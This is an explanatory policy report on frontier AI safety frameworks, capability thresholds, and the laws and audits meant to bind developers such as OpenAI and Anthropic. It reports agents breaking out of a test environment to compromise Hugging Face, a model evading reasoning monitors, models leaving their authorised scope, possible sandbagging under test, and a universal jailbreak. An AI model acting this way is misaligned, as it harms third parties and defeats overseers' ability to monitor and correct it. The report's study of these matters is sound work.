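Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort small firms. If 2% succeed and each success costs the firm $1 million, the expected harm is $20 million a year. With a new model, they make 1,200 attempts and 5% succeed, so the expected harm rises by $40 million to $60 million.

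If the model can carry out these attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended firms, it meets OpenAI's High threshold. It may not meet Google DeepMind's, because $40 million a year in expected harm, though substantial, is hardly "at severe scale". If the attacks became so cheap that criminals made 40,000 attempts, still with a 5% success rate, the expected harm would rise to $2 billion. The same model might then meet both thresholds, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

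Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to what people care about. OpenAI's is a proxy, but a tester can check in a laboratory whether a model meets it, without predicting how many criminals will use the model.

Harm also depends on who can use the model, so the calculation includes a multiplier for access. The multiplier is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, 2 when anyone can download it and strip out its safeguards, and close to 0 when only the developer's staff can use it. For a model like Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, a figure they take from Californian law, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

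### Which numbers are guesses

The main figure this estimate takes from outside sources is the yearly worldwide cost of cybercrime, $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divided this cost among ten pathways, choosing the number of attempts, success rates and harm per success so that the total came to $500 billion. They also guessed the number of extra attempts that AI makes possible and the multipliers for access, as they acknowledge.

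The paper's estimate depends on uncertain inputs, such as the success rate of attacks on large companies. It uses 60%, because Mythos Preview completed six out of ten attempts, but elsewhere the paper multiplies the chances of success at each stage of such an attack and gets 8.4%. It flags this sevenfold difference as an open question. The paper also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders at all, and acknowledges that this makes the estimate too high.

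Another simplification makes the dollar estimate too low. It includes only the extra attempts that AI makes possible. In the extortion example, that would be 200 attempts with a 5% success rate, or $10 million. The estimate would leave out the other $30 million, which comes from the higher success rate of the original 1,000 attempts.

Most of the $67.9 billion comes from simple, high-volume crime such as phishing. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completed the 32-step attack would still add $49.9 billion. The estimate is therefore of little use in deciding how well a model must perform on sophisticated attacks before safeguards apply.

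Anterola and colleagues propose that every company should apply stronger safeguards once a model can complete the 32-step attack at all, using a fixed amount of computing and a number of attempts set in advance. They fix the amount of computing because models succeed more often when they can work for longer. To avoid relying on one lucky run, the rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the statistical method they chose, a single success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so one completed attack is still enough to trigger the stronger safeguards.

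### Why biology has no number

All three companies have a threshold for models that would help people with modest skills or resources make biological weapons, and they word it fairly similarly. Anterola and colleagues still found no number they could defend, because there is almost no data to put into the formula. Cybercrime leaves breach reports and insurance claims, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can measure how often people try them or how often they succeed. Experts can estimate the missing figures, but there are no outcomes to check the estimates against.

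It is also hard to infer an attacker's probability of success from a model's test score, because the attacker has to complete several stages in a row. Suppose the chances are 50% for a stage that mostly requires information and 10% for each of two stages that require materials and laboratory skill. The overall chance is 0.5%. If a model makes the first stage certain to succeed, the overall chance only doubles, to 1%. If it instead raises one of the laboratory stages to 50%, the overall chance rises to 2.5%. Existing tests mostly measure information, on which models already score very well. Anterola and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this kind of calculation, because laboratory automation may make the physical stages easier and some stages can be completed in more than one way.

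Anthropic's trials come closest to measuring the whole chain. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the twofold increase that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so the true figure for Opus 4.5 could be above 2. A model may also do worse on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested.

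Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a threshold should look like. It would apply when a model substantially raised the chance of completing the whole chain, mostly by improving the odds at the difficult stages. Nobody has yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates this requires.

### Automated AI research

A model that speeds up AI research could bring about every other kind of AI harm before anyone is ready, but it doesn't cause one particular kind itself. For this capability, Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the speed of progress instead of estimating harm.

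OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for "several months". Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the rate, which it explains as two years' normal progress in one. If "several" means three, both amount to 12 months' extra progress. Three months at five times the normal rate gives 15 months' progress, and a year at double the rate gives 24. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is compatible with either.

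The proposed common threshold is progress at five times the trend rate for at least three months, measured on an index that combines many AI tests. Mythos Preview scored 161 on this index, which is 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4 and well below the threshold. The baseline comes from only two earlier models, and some scores were read off a chart.

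A threshold of five times the trend should be easy to agree on, because all three companies have in effect already accepted it, but it can miss a steady acceleration. Progress at three times the trend for two years would never reach it, but would meet Anthropic's own threshold if automation plausibly explained much of the increase. The test also lags, because a model's score reflects research done before that model could help with it.

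### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, graded 12 developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any framework for each criterion:

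| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Such a company would score 54% overall, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from other industries without waiting for new science. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

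Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they hadn't already thought of. None reached 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI were also weak, and often only described future research.

These grades rate written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. The benchmark is also demanding for a field only a few years old. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the work it comes from. Anthropic's score applies to a policy that the company replaced two months later.

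### Acting before the tests are conclusive

In 2025, companies began to apply safeguards without being sure that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this in May, when it provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In August, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biology, but treated the model as if it did.

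OpenAI extended this approach to cybersecurity in December. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

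Published thresholds prompted these decisions, but management chose how much uncertainty to accept. OpenAI's framework requires work on safeguards to begin when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, but doesn't define "likely". One company might act at a 10% chance and another only at 60%, and both could call themselves cautious. Acting early is better than waiting for proof, since the tests may underestimate what a model can do.

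Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons refers to a model that would "significantly help" threat actors. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company acknowledged that, taken at face value, this wording already applied to many models. It said that such a very literal reading didn't match the risks its policy was about, and concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. It also said it would probably revise the wording. The wording may well be poor, but Anthropic decided this for itself, in a case where following the wording would have counted against its own model.

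### Anthropic changes its pause pledge

Anthropic had pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

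Management rewrote the rule without being prompted by a test result or threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that the new policy describes safety as "a collective action problem", in which the risk depends on several developers. If a careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the rivals will build the most advanced models, and the world may be no safer.

But every company can make the same argument. If three developers are within a few weeks of each other, none has a significant lead, so a rule like this wouldn't require any of them to pause, even though close competition is when each is most tempted to cut corners. The new condition would also be harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to know what the rivals have built but not yet released.

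### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra are the most thorough test of a published threshold so far. The company described them in four 2026 posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview*.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls |
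| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The threshold clearly had an effect. OpenAI had published the definition 16 months earlier and applied it unchanged to its own flagship model, despite the considerable disadvantage to itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

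It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the instruction to "halt further development". It paused the work that didn't meet its new controls and continued the rest. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, so continuing was allowed if the new controls amounted to one. OpenAI also didn't formally classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, in the same post that announced its safeguards were good enough for release, so its public account includes no period when Astra was officially Critical and its safeguards were officially insufficient.

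Under the framework, OpenAI was also expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August the company was still planning the revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later OpenAI classified Astra using the 2025 definition.

Classifying Astra required judgement because the definition of the stricter level refers to flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI reported a perfect score on a test that uses known flaws, strong results on a newer set of 20, and expert assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These results are alarming, but a critic could ask whether they amount to "many" systems. Given this doubt, OpenAI chose the stricter level.

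Deciding that the safeguards were sufficient took at least as much judgement, because the framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and gives no number. In tests that tried to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems are supposed to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. It acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

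One of the other systems monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI disclosed at release that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to, and that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to break security restrictions. Readers can see that one safeguard had become weaker and another stronger, but they have no published standard for judging whether the combination was good enough.

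### The pauses and the shelved release

In July, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI immediately paused work in its research clusters that let its leading models run code or use tools with internet access. This was the first pause that summer, and it was unrelated to any capability threshold. OpenAI's framework requires a review when safeguards don't work as expected, but it doesn't require a pause.

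The later two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on models intended for release. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons. It held back its largest run for longer because it wanted more evidence that the models behaved as intended. The framework had no threshold for this, and OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing document. Management made a fresh judgment, with the Critical threshold as one of its reasons.

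OpenAI also adopted a much more explicit limit for its own staff. When its monitoring finds a likely violation of an important security boundary, it alerts the responsible teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor could check whether they followed this rule from two timestamps and a record of the decision. The rule resembles the halts in trading, but people have to carry it out, and only OpenAI holds the records.

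In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Outsiders can't tell when that condition is met, because it depends on the company's own confidence.

OpenAI then shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision more specifically to the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The 2025 framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model at the Critical level,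 so OpenAI's own policy gave it grounds for the decision. But OpenAI had published no figure for how reliably a model must stay in scope.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also uses safety cases, as the new UN rules for automated vehicles do, but it mainly assesses them itself, whereas a carmaker has to convince an authority. OpenAI's determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee.

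### Flexibility and its critics

The companies have good reasons not to bind themselves to fixed scores. Tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI had to build a new set of test security flaws because Astra might have seen the old ones in training. A model may also do well on a test for reasons that have little to do with real danger. Some early wording turns out to be wrong, as Anthropic argued about its upper threshold for biological weapons.

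OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first assess that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition still allows a large reduction if the rival's safeguards are much weaker. Stelling and colleagues object that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

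Critics also object to phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" in commitments about important steps such as pausing. These phrases preserve flexibility, but outsiders can't use them to predict what a company will do or to check later whether it kept its word. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 revision clearly better than the previous version but "underspecified". It concludes that the revised framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

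In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers. It said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework but accused it of quietly reducing its commitments. "Quietly" seems unfair on this point, because OpenAI listed the removal in a change log and gave its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification, which makes it difficult to tell whether a company has learned something or become less willing to keep its commitments.

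Flexibility lets a company be stricter or more lenient than its published limit, and a framework could treat the two differently. OpenAI needed no permission to restrict Astra before the tests were conclusive, and requiring it would be foolish. But a framework could require a company that wants to raise a threshold, drop a pledge or set aside the literal wording to publish its reasons and then wait a fixed period, say 60 days, before relying on the change. The company could still correct bad wording, but not just as a finished model was about to cross the threshold.

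## Laws and audits that bind frontier developers to their published limits

A company that publishes a safety framework can usually rewrite or ignore it without breaking any law. California, New York and the European Union have begun to change that. Their laws mostly let developers set their own thresholds, but require them to write the thresholds down, follow them and report serious failures. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and note that only a few jurisdictions are turning such practices into legal requirements.

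Like California's law, the SEC's market access rule lets each broker choose its own trading limits. But the SEC also requires those limits to be appropriate, so it can fault a firm whose limit is too loose. California has no such requirement for safety frameworks, so a developer with a weak threshold can comply by describing it accurately and following it.

### What California requires

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers *frontier developers*, which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

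A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets and tests its thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. It must also "comply with" the framework, so commitments that would otherwise be voluntary are legally binding.

The framework must address *catastrophic risk*, which includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An AI-run cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property could be catastrophic under the law but fall far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". This gap may be one reason OpenAI later issued a companion document about its legal duties.

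With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require it to involve any. The developer must also send summaries of the risks from internal use of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model and publish the change a few weeks later, although the report required at release might reveal the change.

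Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Legislators limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. For example, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

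The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents doesn't seem to meet that condition. It might fall into another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It can therefore be unclear whether an AI system's break-in at a real company is reportable.

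Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has to report incidents but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. When the governor signed it in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. It also announced an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and higher fines for repeated violations.

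Congress could override both state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Companies can show that they comply by signing and following the code, or by other means. The code requires a safety framework, as California does, but companies send most of their documentation to the European Commission and publish less of it.

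| | California | New York | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | The Attorney General | The Attorney General, with a new oversight office | The European Commission |

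For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider that refuses access.

### Why the laws count computing power

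Legislators want to cover the most capable models, but capability is hard to define in a statute, so they use the amount of training computation as a proxy. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations.

A common estimate for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 40 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is almost ten times the EU's threshold but 4% below California's. California also counts later training, so another 5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning would put the model above the state's threshold.

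The developer can do this sum before training begins, whereas it can't know how dangerous the model will be until the model exists. But the amount of computing used in training predicts danger only roughly, and is probably becoming a worse guide. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. That extra computing doesn't count toward the limit because it isn't training. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training.

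Outsiders can't calculate training compute from parameters and tokens if the developer keeps those numbers secret. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account whether people other than the developer can verify that they apply. The legislature would still have to adopt any change.

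The revenue condition leaves a second gap, because a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train a model far above the computing threshold without owing California a framework. SB 53 also does not appear to cover a company that downloads another developer's frontier model and uses little computing power to train it for hacking, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount. Downloadable models matter more as they improve, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts the best of them less than a year behind the leading closed models.

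### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High and treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

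Within days The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken state law by releasing the model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied. Nolan (2026) reports both positions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The complaint was about safeguards against *misalignment*, meaning that the model works against its developer, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. It was not about safeguards against criminals, which OpenAI had introduced.

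The Preparedness Framework lists each threshold in a table, with one column for the associated risk and another for the safeguards. For High cyber ability, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. According to the risk column, a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

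The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, to mean that a High cyber rating alone required the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant them to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it would clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

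The layout favours The Midas Project's reading, because someone looking for OpenAI's obligations will naturally read the column that lists them. But OpenAI's reading has some support, since the framework calls these safeguards "risk-specific" and the column beside them describes the risk. Under long-range autonomy, the framework also requires a misalignment safeguards report for any model with High capabilities in any tracked category. OpenAI was also treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, so read literally, the framework required a report regardless of the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI could answer that a requirement listed under long-range autonomy applies only to models with that capability.

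The missing safeguards themselves are hardly in dispute. OpenAI's system card acknowledges that the company monitored internal use only after the fact, which wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If High safeguards were otherwise due, the question of a breach therefore comes down to two things:

| | The model has long-range autonomy | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
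| A High cyber rating is enough | Breach | Breach |
| Long-range autonomy is also necessary | Breach | No breach |

OpenAI's position depends on both the second reading being correct and the model lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that the model hadn't demonstrated this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed the result. But OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

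There was some evidence on the other side. Two months earlier, according to Axios, OpenAI had said its models were increasingly able to work autonomously for longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release, saw it still finding new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex met OpenAI's definition, which requires the ability to run a complete attack, including deceiving people where necessary.

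The weak point in OpenAI's defence is that it treated the two conditions differently. It couldn't rule out High cyber ability, so it assumed the model had it. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but it took the lack of evidence as enough to assume the model didn't have it. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading.

The law doesn't settle whether a company can fix its wording in a note published with the model. If the note materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a new version with a justification. If it only explained what the framework already meant, a court would have to decide whether the original wording could be read that way. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by adding one sentence to the safeguards column saying whether autonomy mattered and which test would show it.

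The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Under SB 53, The Midas Project can't take the question to court itself.

After the Hugging Face attack in July, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of OpenAI's internal models seemed to have met the framework's Critical cyber threshold, and asked whether the company disputed this. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, thought a plain reading supported Calvin. SB 53 does not assign any official to classify the model, so OpenAI's own classification stands unless the Attorney General challenges it.

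### What different kinds of access can establish

The critics built their case from two published documents. An auditor with more access could have answered questions that they could only raise.

The company's documents are enough to show what it promised and whether its public statements agree with one another. In this case, they revealed the missing condition in the safeguards column and OpenAI's admission about its monitoring. But the company writes these documents itself, and they can't show whether it did what they describe.

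An auditor could interview staff to find out when OpenAI noticed the ambiguity. If the Safety Advisory Group had discussed long-range autonomy before deciding on the release, that would support OpenAI's account of what it had meant. If staff questioned the wording only after someone noticed that the safeguards weren't ready, the note would look more like an excuse. People misremember and protect their employers, so the auditor would also need emails and minutes from the time.

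SB 53 gives the state a little of this access by protecting employees who manage safety risks if they report violations or serious dangers to the Attorney General. The California State Assembly analysis notes that legislators removed contractors from this protection, although contractors may do some of the testing.

Of these methods, only testing examines the model directly. The UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours trying to get past GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber safeguards and found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that works on many forbidden requests. The jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of the requests in a set OpenAI supplied, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI's own testers found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, but they tested earlier models and only one of the safeguards, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

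Testers can prove that a safeguard can fail by jailbreaking the model, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because another tester might have succeeded. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model can behave better during an audit than in deployment. Even a perfect test of the model wouldn't show whether the company followed its procedures.

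An auditor with continuing access to a company's systems and logs could see how widely staff used a model internally, whether anyone switched off its monitoring, and whether managers changed a threshold shortly before a result came in. At OpenAI, she could also check whether staff follow the company's 30-minute rule for security alerts. A yearly visit could easily miss a two-week lapse if the logs were gone by the time she arrived.

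The drawbacks are mostly about security and independence. Someone with constant access to a frontier developer's systems is an attractive target for spies. She may also become friendly with the people she is supposed to check, and she would find it harder to leave than an auditor who visits once a year would.

### Who gets that access

The Commission's powers come closest to compulsory testing, because it can obtain access to a model and bring in its own experts. The United States does not yet have compulsory audits, but Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly independent ones from 2028. Those audits will establish more if auditors can run tests and inspect internal records than if they can only read what the company gives them.

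Companies have voluntarily offered some access. OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could have the continuing access that auditors lack, if the companies let them see the right systems and publish unwelcome findings. However, companies can normally withdraw access they grant voluntarily.

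Later that month, the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord at the White House. According to CBS News, it commits them to "robust internal controls" but is voluntary. "Robust" is a standard in Kaplow's sense. The accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor improves on purely internal checks, but nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord.

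OpenAI alone is subject to another source of leverage, the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when it restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers the most important to be a requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. The duty is strong as written, but an outsider would struggle to prove what a director had considered.

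### California takes OpenAI to court

The Hugging Face attack led to the largest legal case so far, but mainly under older laws. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, faulting it for not confirming that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026). In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office says OpenAI may have violated consumer protection, data privacy and other laws.

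California opened a formal investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI responded that it had investigated the incident openly and that the suit appeared to single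 it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

None of the press reports mentions a claim under SB 53. One likely reason is that the older laws allow broader remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. He may also have found it easier to argue that the attack endangered the public than that it violated a particular sentence in OpenAI's framework.

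A company's published promises can still matter in such a case. Bonta calls OpenAI's assurances about safety and security deceptive, and precise assurances are easier to compare with what happened.

The case also shows that even a prosecutor may get little by requesting information, whereas an auditor with continuing access would already have had the logs. The complaint says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

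### Objections to binding companies to their own words

If the law punishes a company for breaking its promises, the company has a reason to promise less. The GPT-5.3-Codex case gives some support to this worry. OpenAI responded to the complaint by saying it would clarify its wording, but by its own account the clearer version would require safeguards in fewer cases. A company that had written "we will consider appropriate safeguards" would have been much harder to accuse. Johnston described SB 53's minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

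The duty to justify material changes makes a retreat more visible, and a company might lose some trust with customers and governments if its wording is vague, but these pressures are fairly weak. Lawmakers could apply stronger pressure by prescribing part of the content, as the EU's code does by setting out what a framework must include. California could require every threshold to come with a named test, the result that triggers it and the safeguards that follow, while still letting companies choose the numbers.

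In New York City's bias audits, auditors depend on their clients for income. This problem could be worse for audits of frontier models, because only a few companies build them and an auditor who upset one might lose a large share of her work. The British and American government bodies that examined GPT-5.3-Codex could report failures without losing a client, though their early access depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

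Companies argue, with some justification, that publishing the details of their safeguards would help attackers. SB 53 lets them remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This allows a later check, but only by someone who can obtain that version.

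Incident reports are even more secret, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of them each year. The summaries may show how many incidents the office reviewed, but probably not whether a particular company reported its incidents. The state could publish each report's date and the developer's name without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

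A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that the cost of safety teams, monitoring and review committees could create a "moat" that protects companies like OpenAI from smaller rivals. SB 53's revenue threshold addresses much of this concern, since a start-up has only to provide a basic report on each model, report incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk. The threshold will matter more if lawmakers add requirements such as yearly audits. Setting it too low would make small developers pay for audits that only large ones can easily afford, while setting it too high could leave the developer of a dangerous model unaudited.

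## Machine-enforced rules for AI agents

A safety framework limits what a developer does with a model, but a business that gives a model access to its email, files and payments needs narrower limits on each action the model takes. An *AI agent* is a system in which a language model is given a task in ordinary language, then repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it has finished. Most of the actions are calls to tools, such as a database or an email program. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the sequence of steps in a task the *execution path*.

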